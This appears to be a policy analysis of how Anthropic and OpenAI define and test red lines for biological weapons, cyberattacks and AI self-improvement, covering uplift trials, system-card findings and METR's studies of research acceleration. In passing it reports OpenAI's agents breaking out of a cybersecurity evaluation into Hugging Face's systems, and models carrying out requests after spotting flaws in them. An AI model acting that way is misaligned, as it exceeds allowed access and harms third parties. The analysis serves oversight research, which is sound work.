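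Supporters of open models reply that defenders need them too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. A critic quoted there thinks this benefit is overstated, because a hospital can't change tactics in a week as a criminal gang can. This objection seems even stronger for biology, because defenders can't update a population's immunity the way they update software.

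The argument from available alternatives is weakest for a developer about to publish the weights of a leading model. By definition, no equally capable model is available to download, so the release adds the full difference in capability between the new model and the best one people can already download. The developer can't reverse the release. In the example, the success rate anyone could achieve would rise from 6% to 10%, and every other developer could then cite 10% as its baseline.

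## How can help to a state program or an expert team be assessed?

Researchers can recruit novices and count how many finish a laboratory task. Developers have also drawn red lines for more capable groups, such as teams of trained scientists with money and perhaps government support. These lines mostly concern novel weapons, meaning agents that nobody has made before. No experiment on the scale of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has tested one of these red lines, and it is hard to see how one could.

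Very few such teams exist, and a trial would need many of them. If, to use invented figures, an expert team had a 5% chance of developing a novel weapon without a model and a 15% chance with one, researchers would need about 140 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Anthropic describes the team it has in mind as a program with millions of dollars available. At $2 million each, 280 teams would cost $560 million. The teams would also need years, and by then the model would be long out of date. No responsible researcher could ask them to try, because any team that succeeded would have created a new weapon.

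The baseline is also secret. Governments do not publish what their weapons programs can do, so an outsider can't tell whether a model would give a program something it lacks. A program that already employs a leading specialist may gain little from a model that imitates one. OpenAI has said that nobody can fully study the nuclear risk outside a classified setting. Much more of the relevant science is public in biology, but a weapons program's existing capabilities are no easier to find out.

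Developers therefore study scientists with ordinary doctorates instead of weapons scientists, give them a harmless problem instead of the weapon, allow two days instead of several years, and have an expert judge a written plan instead of measuring a result. The value of this evidence depends on exactly how the red line is defined, and Anthropic has changed its definition twice.

### Three versions of Anthropic's line

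Anthropic added its first line of this kind on 31 March 2025 and called it CBRN-4. A model would cross it by substantially uplifting weapons development in "moderately resourced state programs" with relevant expert teams. The policy's examples of such uplift were designing novel weapons, substantially accelerating existing processes, and dramatically reducing technical barriers.

An appendix defined the same line differently. To cross it, a model had to help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate the capabilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The two definitions can give different results. A model that halved the time a state program needed would match the example about acceleration but might still leave a team of new PhDs far below world class. The appendix's definition has a practical advantage because new PhDs are much easier to recruit for a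 test than state weapons scientists.

In version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the reference to states. A model would now cross the line if it could "significantly help threat actors" create or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons. The policy mentions "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" only as an example of such actors. Anthropic also raised the required scale of harm to damage far beyond that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and left out nuclear and radiological weapons.

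Under the current wording of CB-2, which dates from 26 May 2026, a model crosses the line if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic explains that a well-resourced team with such a model could carry out the whole project, from designing the agent to deploying it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic says it changed the wording to "better track the threat model of concern".

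| Version | Actor | Help that crosses the line | Scale of harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Moderately resourced state programs with expert teams | "Substantially uplift" their development capabilities | Not stated | The world of 2023, as for the policy in general |
| February 2026 | Threat actors, e.g. moderately resourced expert-backed teams | "Significantly help" them create or obtain, and deploy, weapons | Far beyond COVID-19 | Not stated |
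| May 2026 | A well-resourced team | Replace a world-leading specialist across the whole project | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |

Four footnotes contain much of the detail in the current version. One gives the example of a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top international programs. Anthropic adds that it is interested in teams that would be realistic for threat actors. This team is more specific than any actor in the novice lines, and a researcher could recruit similar people.

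Another footnote gives "hundreds" as an example of a small number of specialists. This number determines how capable a model must be to cross the line. If 5,000 people could supply the missing expertise, a model that replaced one of them would not cross the line, however dangerous the result, because the expertise would not count as scarce. An assessor therefore has to estimate how many people could do something that, by definition, nobody has done.

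The third footnote sets the baseline at 2023, so rivals' newer models can't raise it. The last footnote sets the scale of harm at COVID-19 or worse, which is a lower bar than "far beyond". The May revision therefore covers more weapons but a narrower kind of help.

Suppose a team has a 5% chance of success with the AI models of 2023, a 15% chance with the new model, and a 30% chance if it recruits a leading specialist instead. The new model triples the team's chance, which most people would call significant help, so it crosses the February line. But it adds only 10 of the 25 percentage points that the specialist would add, so it does not replace the specialist and does not cross the narrower May line.

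There is a good argument for the newer test of whether a model can replace scarce expertise. Almost any useful tool, including laboratory software and a good library, helps a team of scientists, so a line at "significant help" could include every capable model. A shortage of expertise plausibly limits such teams, and a developer can ask experts whether a model supplies what is missing. But a weapons program can become more dangerous without a perfect replacement for a specialist. A line based on replacement leaves out any added risk from speed, better planning or failures that set the program back less, at least until the model can also fully replace the specialist.

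The definition also leaves out the strongest programs, because a state that already employs one of the few hundred specialists doesn't need to recruit one. A model might still save such a state years.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

A model reaches OpenAI's corresponding line, the Critical threshold, if it can either enable experts to develop novel threats or carry out the whole process without people.

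The first route resembles Anthropic's line but has no condition about scarcity. A model that let an ordinary expert develop a threat previously beyond that person would seem to qualify, even if thousands of better experts could have managed alone. But "enable" suggests that the expert would otherwise have failed, so a model that only sped up a capable team might not reach the threshold, just as it might not cross CB-2.

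The second route has no human user and so avoids the problem of measuring uplift. Researchers could connect a model to an automated laboratory, give it a harmless organism to work on, and see whether it finished. Today's automated laboratories still depend on people, as the one in Shanghai did when its equipment failed. Even so, researchers could test this ability by experiment, which they can't do for a model's effect on a secret program.

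The consequences of crossing the line also differ. OpenAI requires a halt in development at Critical, whereas Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. A company that would have to stop development has a stronger motive to conclude that the line hasn't been crossed.

### What Anthropic found when it tested Claude Mythos 5

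The judgement was easy in February 2026, when Anthropic concluded in its *Risk Report* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet provide uplift to well-resourced actors trying to produce novel weapons.

In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, which describes the tests made before release, Anthropic (2026) judged that the model did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The model could probably speed up expert teams working on novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". In a few areas, it might already be able to replace world-class experts.

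The evidence came from people and from automated tests. Specialists in biological defence, some from the consultancy Deloitte, took part in red-teaming, which means trying to get dangerous help from a model. Anthropic reports that two biologists rated Mythos 5 equal to or better than a knowledgeable specialist. Several reviewers said that, within the bounds of published knowledge, it gave design help that few people could provide on demand. Chemists gave similar or higher ratings.

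Two further exercises looked more like uplift trials. In one, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three worked with the internet alone. Anthropic found significant uplift, at a moderate level overall. The comparison is welcome, but a trial of ten people can show very little. Comparing each person who had the model with each person who did not gives 21 pairs, and a standard rank test would reach the usual 5% level only if the person with the model did better in at least 20 of them.

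In the other exercise, five teams each combined a biologist, an expert in operations and an experienced user of AI models. They developed catastrophic scenarios with the model's help and reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. All five chose the same main class of agent, and scrutiny revealed critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic mentions no teams that worked without the model, so the reported uplift depends on the participants' own estimates of how they would have done without it.

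Anthropic got its strongest single sign of CB-2 capability from a harmless task. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5.

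Those figures suggest, but don't establish, that the teams worked about 36 times faster than usual and that access to the model erased the specialists' advantage. The graders estimated the time without AI rather than measuring it. Every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how far apart specialists and generalists would have been without it. With only six teams, a random ranking would put generalists in the top two places one time in five.

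The automated tests covered narrower skills. In one, the model was given a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, and it had to predict the scores of others and design new sequences to score highly. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had given the same problem to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of that group at prediction, and one of its eight attempts produced a better design than any of theirs.

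In the other test, the model predicted which of 1,000 unpublished variants of a harmless virus's shell would assemble correctly. Earlier models did worse when the testers supplied potentially misleading training data, but Mythos 5's performance did not drop, which Anthropic took as a sign of better scientific judgement. The company calls each test an early indicator that is "necessary but insufficient". The tests are good evidence about steps that a novel project might involve, but a specialist's value may come from other contributions.

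### Why Anthropic decided that the line was not crossed

Anthropic considered two of Mythos 5's weaknesses the most disqualifying. The model was poor at open-ended invention. It combined and extended published work reliably but seldom produced anything reviewers considered new, and when it did, people needed their own expertise to tell promising ideas from speculation. It also had poor strategic judgement. It accepted whatever framing a user supplied, gave optimistic plans that it retracted under pressure from reviewers, and sometimes identified a flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway.

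These are sensible things to look for under the May wording. A team with several recent PhDs can already read the literature and run experiments. It would presumably want a world-leading specialist to suggest new ideas or warn that a plan won't work. A model that is weak at both has not replaced that specialist, even if it answers most factual questions better.

Anthropic also gave general reasons for doubt: it could not test whether the model's biological designs would work, AI models tend to do worse in real work than in well-defined tests, and getting the best science out of them still takes expertise in both science and AI. The need for expertise matters less for the CB-2 actor than for a novice, because a program with millions of dollars can hire someone who is good with AI models. Anthropic expected better tools and prompts to reduce some of the faults that reviewers had noticed, such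 as invented citations and forgotten constraints in long sessions.

The decision therefore depended on how much weight to give two conflicting kinds of evidence. The model mostly did well on tests with clear scores, but experts' judgements of its invention and strategy were mostly unfavourable. No formula combines the two, and the company described Mythos 5 as near the border.

### Would Mythos 5 have crossed the earlier lines?

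Anthropic revised CB-2 two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 system card, when it had presumably already seen many of the results. This timing is a reason to ask how the model would have done under the previous wording.

On one reading, the model would have crossed the February line. That line was about significantly helping threat actors such as expert-backed teams, and Anthropic used nearly the same words when it said it thought the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. The February Risk Report supports this reading, because in it the company cited the lack of uplift to such actors when it described Opus 4.6. If that was a reason to think Opus 4.6 posed little danger, uplift to such actors should have weighed heavily in the assessment of the next model.

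On the other reading, the resemblance is misleading. The February line required weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, and the June statement about Mythos 5 doesn't specify that scale. Anthropic also gave moderately resourced teams as its example, while the June statement concerns well-resourced teams, which may be able to use help that a poorer team could not. The line also covered both creating and deploying a weapon, and every plan in the team exercise had critical gaps.

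The first reading seems more natural, though it is not certain. The difference in resources is slight, because the February text gave the moderately resourced team only as an example. The scale of harm is a more serious objection, because a model might help a team make something terrible without helping it make something far worse than COVID-19.

The result under the 2025 line also depends on which part of the text is applied. Under the main text, "substantially accelerating existing processes" was enough, and Anthropic expected Mythos 5 to accelerate expert teams. Under the appendix, new PhDs using the model would have had to approach the level of a world-class weapons team, which is doubtful given the model's weaknesses in invention and judgement.

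A different verdict might not have changed the release much. The company's plan for models that cross CB-2 was the same in February as in June, and it carried out much of that plan anyway. It released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new classifiers that send requests involving advanced biology research to a weaker model. Only vetted users would get the full biological capabilities, through Mythos 5.

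A finding that the model had crossed CB-2 would have mattered more for security. For models that cross this line, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft of the model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. This would probably require security level 4 on RAND's five-level scale. Yet Anthropic thought that a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting at the unprotected model, for example by stealing its weights, though it did not believe that such states were prioritising this. After such a finding, Anthropic would have had to discuss in its next Risk Report whether it met the recommended standard, which it apparently did not. The recommendation isn't binding, but admitting that would have been uncomfortable for the company.

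None of this shows that Anthropic changed the wording to avoid that result. Outsiders can raise the question only because Anthropic disclosed the revision, published the evidence on both sides and stated the uplift plainly. But when a developer rewrites a red line while testing a model that is close to it, readers can't easily tell whether the new definition is better or just more convenient for the developer.

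### The August report and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's next Risk Report came out in August 2026 and covered events up to 15 July. It rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, according to a news story carried by the brokerage Webull. Anthropic had given the same rating in almost the same words in February. Between those dates, it had gone from thinking that its best model could not uplift well-resourced actors to thinking that a model could uplift them significantly. In June it had at least added that the risk was higher than for any previous model. A label such as "low" evidently covers a range wide enough to hide a change that is visible in the underlying analysis.

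The August report also disclosed one instance in which people had used models without the required biological safeguards. The company fixed the fault and found no evidence of misuse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's report but had not, and thought it should do so next time.

Claude Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic again concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2 and described its gains over Mythos 5 as modest. Biologists gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved experts meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had tested both models rated the new one as equal or worse. No expert had yet given any model a 4, the score closest to CB-2.

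Anthropic also repeated the crop exercise with two specialist and three generalist teams. The specialists did marginally better, reversing the June result. Graders still couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. The specialists' remaining advantage was in details, such as spotting a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not flagged. With five or six teams each time, the reversal may be due to chance, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the earlier finding that generalists had won.

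The company also tested a less expert group, its own STEM fellows, who tried to design a novel or enhanced agent under instructions similar to the experts'. The model contributed substantially to the design, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows found they needed their own subject knowledge to ask useful questions.

Anthropic listed two more disqualifying weaknesses. Mythos 5.1 almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers, an error that only someone familiar with the field would catch. It also misjudged how much detail a plan needed and ignored limits on space and staff. The red-teamers used an earlier version of the model without its safeguards, and Anthropic suspected these faults were somewhat worse in that version. If so, the finished model was more capable than the tests showed, and Anthropic accepted that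 this modestly reduced its confidence.

Outside reviewers of the public evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2, but they were less satisfied with how Anthropic reached that view. The expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three rated the model on chemical weapons, and they disagreed so widely that adding or removing one could change the overall result.

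The reviewers also objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any independent test of the model's chemical and biological abilities before release, although it had arranged outside tests for other risks. They proposed that a third party see all the unpublished evidence, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusion, and they cited SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report as a description of how this could work. Such a review would suit this red line particularly well because the evidence is largely expert opinion about material that is too dangerous to publish. Readers of the system card therefore have to take on trust both the conclusion and most of the evidence for it.

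### Who the real users are

All these tests rest on an assumption about who would use a model to develop a weapon. Until recently there was little evidence for or against it, because examples of biological misuse came mostly from research settings, as The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* points out. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* added some real cases. It describes misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and biology is one of its seven subjects.

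The broadcaster WDBO reported that unnamed actors had tried to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, and that one request was about making a virus more harmful. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the findings before publication, told The New York Times that they included "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. If that is right, the 2025 line described a real kind of actor, and the 2026 line, which drops the word "state", refers less directly to some of the most important users it covers.

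The cases provide much less evidence about uplift. People use tools that turn out not to help, and nobody knows how far these actors would have got without Claude. They were also using weaker models. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models except one case of illicit distillation (training another model on a model's answers), so the biology cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. In February, the company had judged the best Opus model of the time unable to uplift such actors. Either the actors disagreed with that judgment, or they wanted ordinary help with the many routine parts of a scientific project, which a red line about replacing specialists doesn't count.

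The cases also do not show what share of dangerous users work for states. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found, rather than typical ones. It could choose only from people it had caught, which leaves out any state program that runs a downloadable model on its own computers.

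## Do red lines for cyberattacks and AI research have the same problem?

Biological red lines are hard to test because people have to do the physical work and researchers can't ask anyone to attempt the real task. Cyberattacks and AI research happen mostly on computers, where a model can sometimes do the whole job while testers watch. Some red lines in these areas therefore don't require comparing people who have the model with people who don't. Others still require that comparison and have much the same difficulties as the biological ones.

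### OpenAI's cyber tiers

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for cyberattacks, as it does for biological and chemical weapons. A Tier 1 model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with attacks that use known methods. A Tier 2 model gives "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by removing the bottlenecks that stop them from attacking on a larger scale. A model reaches Tier 3 if, given suitable tools, it can by itself find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Tier 3 if it can by itself plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

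OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 include coordinated campaigns against several organisations and advice that helps a campaign last longer. A model could therefore help with serious attacks and stay in the lowest tier if the methods were already known.

Tier 2 has the same problem, since OpenAI defines neither "substantial" nor "small organizations". A criminal gang of five and a company of 50 might both count, and the same model could help them by very different amounts. But OpenAI also lists two ways of removing the bottlenecks: automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Testers can check for both abilities by testing the model alone. The High threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework includes the same two ways but doesn't include small organizations, so OpenAI added them later.

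Tier 3 repeats the Critical threshold from 2025 and involves no human user. Testers can give the model a copy of a defended system and a goal, and see whether it gets in. They don't need to recruit anyone or estimate what people could have done without the model, and they can repeat the test on every new model. A success is direct evidence of the ability, whereas a high score on a virology test is only a sign that a model might help somebody. A failure is less informative, because better tools or prompts might get more out of the model. OpenAI therefore treats the results of one round of testing as a lower bound.

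A model's success on its own also gives a rough idea of uplift. Suppose a model working alone breaks into 30% of the test systems, and beginners without it break into none. Beginners with the model should also manage about 30%, because they only have to supply the goal. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, people lost much of the benefit of the models' medical knowledge because they had to describe the problem and interpret the answers. An attack that the model runs by itself leaves less room for such losses, provided the model doesn't refuse and the user can set up the tools it needs.

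Such a test mainly misses what people and models can do together. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and the model always succeeds at nine and always fails at the other. Its success rate is zero when it works alone, but 100% with a person who can do the missing step. A developer that tested only for Tier 3 would record no successes, even though the model lets anyone with that one skill carry out the whole attack. Tier 2 could cover this case, but only if the developer studied people using the model.

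Tier 3 also has no baseline, so a model can reach it by doing something that well-funded hackers already do. That seems acceptable for a red line about danger in general, but it doesn't show how much harm the model would add. Testers also can't attack a working hospital or power grid, so they have to use copies, which may lack the staff who would notice an intruder. Even in these tests, the model may not stay inside the copy. METR investigated a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation.

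### When the users are the developer's own researchers

Developers also set red lines for AI research, because models that speed it up could bring new abilities and risks faster than people can check them. In this case, the people the model helps are the developer's own staff. The company knows who they are, keeps records of their work and can ask them to do the real task. This removes two of the obstacles in biology, but the problem of the baseline remains.

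OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement is a model whose impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The baseline is the same researchers in 2024. This is more definite than "meaningful" help because it compares the model's help to a person's. But an assistant helps a researcher with a backlog of code to write much more than one who is waiting for computers to finish an experiment. People OpenAI has hired since 2024 also have no 2024 baseline at the company.

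To measure this directly, OpenAI would have to take AI away from some researchers and give human assistants to others, then compare both groups with researchers who have the model. Even that would measure the gain over working without AI today, not over how researchers worked in 2024.

An AI system can cross the Critical threshold in two ways, and neither requires such an experiment. It can be an agent that does research better than any human scientist, or it can cause a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. The company can get both durations from its own records, but it still has to judge whether the model caused the improvement. It calls this a lagging indicator because it can be confirmed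 only after months of faster progress.

### Anthropic's line at double the rate of progress

Anthropic has revised its line for AI research several times. In October 2024 it added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split this into two thresholds, one for fully automating entry-level research work and one for dramatically accelerating progress. By February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached the entry-level threshold, and the assessments were more subjective than it liked. That month it rewrote the policy and set the new line at the ability to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one.

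Readers pointed out that this wording could mean doubling the rate at which models improve or doubling researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate at which models improve.

A model can now cross Anthropic's line in two ways. One is by being able to replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. As with OpenAI's Tier 3, testers can check for this ability without studying users, but they may run out of hard enough tests. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the model made poor choices on a more open-ended research task.

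The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for which Anthropic does give a number. It must observe or expect progress at double both the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

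Anthropic explains "double" with an example. If a developer uses 3 times as much computing power in a normal year and its algorithms become 3 times as efficient, the combined effect equals a 9-fold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate means making two such years of progress in one year, which is an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). An 18-fold increase would be only about 1.3 normal years of progress.

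The example also shows why doubling progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power still grows 3-fold, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient in a year (81 ÷ 3), a gain that would otherwise take three years (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

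Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that rate with no extra experiments takes nine times as much labour. Under the same assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 20%. Cotra then allows for ideas becoming harder to find and arrives at roughly a tenfold gain in labour, but stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

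### What changed in July 2026

Anthropic revised the line again in July to settle a question that had come up in discussion. Suppose that progress is flat or slowing, but would have been far slower without AI. Has a model crossed the line? Anthropic decided that it has not. These invented figures, in points per year on some index of ability, show the difference:

| Case | Fastest past rate | This year without AI | This year in fact | Compared with no AI | Compared with the past | Crossed? |
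|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 times | The same | No |
| More staff and computing power double the pace | 10 | 18 | 20 | 1.1 times | 2 times | No |
| AI doubles the pace | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 times | 2 times | Yes, if further acceleration seems likely |

The column for this year without AI is the usual unobservable baseline, because Anthropic uses AI and there is no second Anthropic without it to measure. The fastest past rate is recorded. Because Anthropic requires progress to double compared with the past, crossing the line now requires an observable trend, and an estimate of what AI contributed is no longer enough.

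To tell the second case from the third, Anthropic still needs some idea of what would have happened without AI, which it can't observe. But it only has to find it plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, which is much easier than estimating the exact share.

Anthropic intends the line to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI at an increasing pace. If a slowdown from other causes keeps cancelling out AI's help, there may be good reason to expect progress to stay steady. But a company in that position already depends on AI for more than half of its progress. If the slowdown ended, perhaps because new data centres opened, its models could start improving much faster with little warning. The people overseeing them might also have lost track of the research by then, even though its overall pace had never changed.

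### Asking programmers to work without AI

A company could try to get the missing baseline by having some of its staff work without AI. METR has run this kind of experiment with programmers, whose work overlaps with that of AI researchers.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 16 experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20%.

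In the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, METR's Joel Becker (2025) contrasts this result with the rapid gains on benchmarks and explains that reconciling the two means looking at what each measurement rewards. The trial is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores don't necessarily make experts faster, at least for the models of early 2025 and people who already knew their projects thoroughly. It provides little evidence about beginners or today's models.

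In the follow-up, METR (2026) found that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who was willing to join. And it could no longer measure time reliably for developers who ran several AI agents at once.

In the raw results, developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but describes its data as only very weak evidence for the size of the increase.

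The refusals probably made AI look less useful than it was. Suppose AI cuts working time by 10% for half of 100 developers and by 50% for the other half, an average of 30%. If 40 of those who gain most refuse to take part, the average among the remaining 60 is 17%. The control group was a random set of tasks, so the comparison was still fair for the developers who took part, but it was a poor guide to developers in general because those who benefited most were missing.

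A trial at an AI company would probably face stronger resistance, because its researchers use the newest models and compete with other companies. Managers could order people to take part, but staff who rely on AI might work unusually badly without it.

Surveys are much easier to run, and Anthropic used one in its February 2026 Risk Report as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating research. METR reviewed that part of the report and thought the survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

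METR added that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence. Cotra cites informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models now make them about 12 times as productive, which fits Cotra's estimate of tenfold. The same caution applies to these reports, because the developers in METR's first trial couldn't tell whether AI had made them faster or slower.

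### Two judgements in November 2026

METR's next study relied mainly on Anthropic's records. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

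Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the numbers. METR used Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index from Epoch AI to estimate that scores had climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the index might have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

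This comparison needs no control group, because both rates come from observed scores. But it depends on the index and dates chosen, much as an uplift trial depends on its baseline. METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

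Together, the two estimates imply that progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. If the old rate is 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the rate without AI would have been 1.2, and 2 ÷ 1.2 is about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure.

Whether this crosses Anthropic's line depends on what "the rate we'd expect" means. If it means the rate Anthropic would expect this year without AI, 1.7 is too low. If it means the rate past trends would predict, progress has roughly doubled. Cotra compares progress only with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the line.

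A review published the same day shows that the judgement in the summer had been close. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its progress, but by less than a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold.

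METR read the private version of Anthropic's report and calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in that version that its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the overall acceleration might plausibly exceed 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the line by July.

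On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the statement through three versions of the company's prospectus. In early November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. About a week later it said it had done so, basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" and not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

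METR compared two past periods, while Anthropic relied partly on progress it had not yet made. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", allows this. That is sensible because the research behind a faster trend is already finished by the time benchmark scores show it, so a company that waited for the scores would respond late. Anthropic also admitted in the prospectus that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards.

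The disadvantage is that outsiders have little to check. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR lists forecasts of future models' scores among the material it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers.

Anthropic has promised to delay development if it is clearly in the lead and has developed, or "will imminently develop", a model that crosses this threshold. It has judged that Mythos 5.2 does not cross it. It expects future models to do so but has given no date.

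## How do developers decide that a red line has been crossed?

Results from large uplift trials usually arrive too late for a release, so developers rely mostly on proxy evaluations and the judgement of a small group inside the company. Proxy evaluations are quicker tests that developers use as signs that a model may be near a red line. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stronger biological safeguards to a model, although neither had determined that its model had crossed the line.

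### OpenAI's procedure

Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI first runs automated tests, which it calls "scalable evaluations", on every model the framework covers. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached a red line. For biological weapons, the tests cover information about five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and the model's ability to use relevant tools.

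Evaluators try to get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could. They use its highest settings, the best supporting software available, and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI planned to publish the weights, evaluators might also train the model further, as an attacker could.

OpenAI's staff compile the scores, and anything that affects how to interpret them, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can decide that the model has crossed the line and recommend safeguards. If the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, it can decide that the model has not crossed the line. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as red-teaming by experts, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees them.

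The decision also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a high score alone doesn't determine it. OpenAI has no published rule for combining the results if, say, four tests exceed their indicative thresholds and three don't. It also doesn't specify how much uplift a deep dive would have to find.
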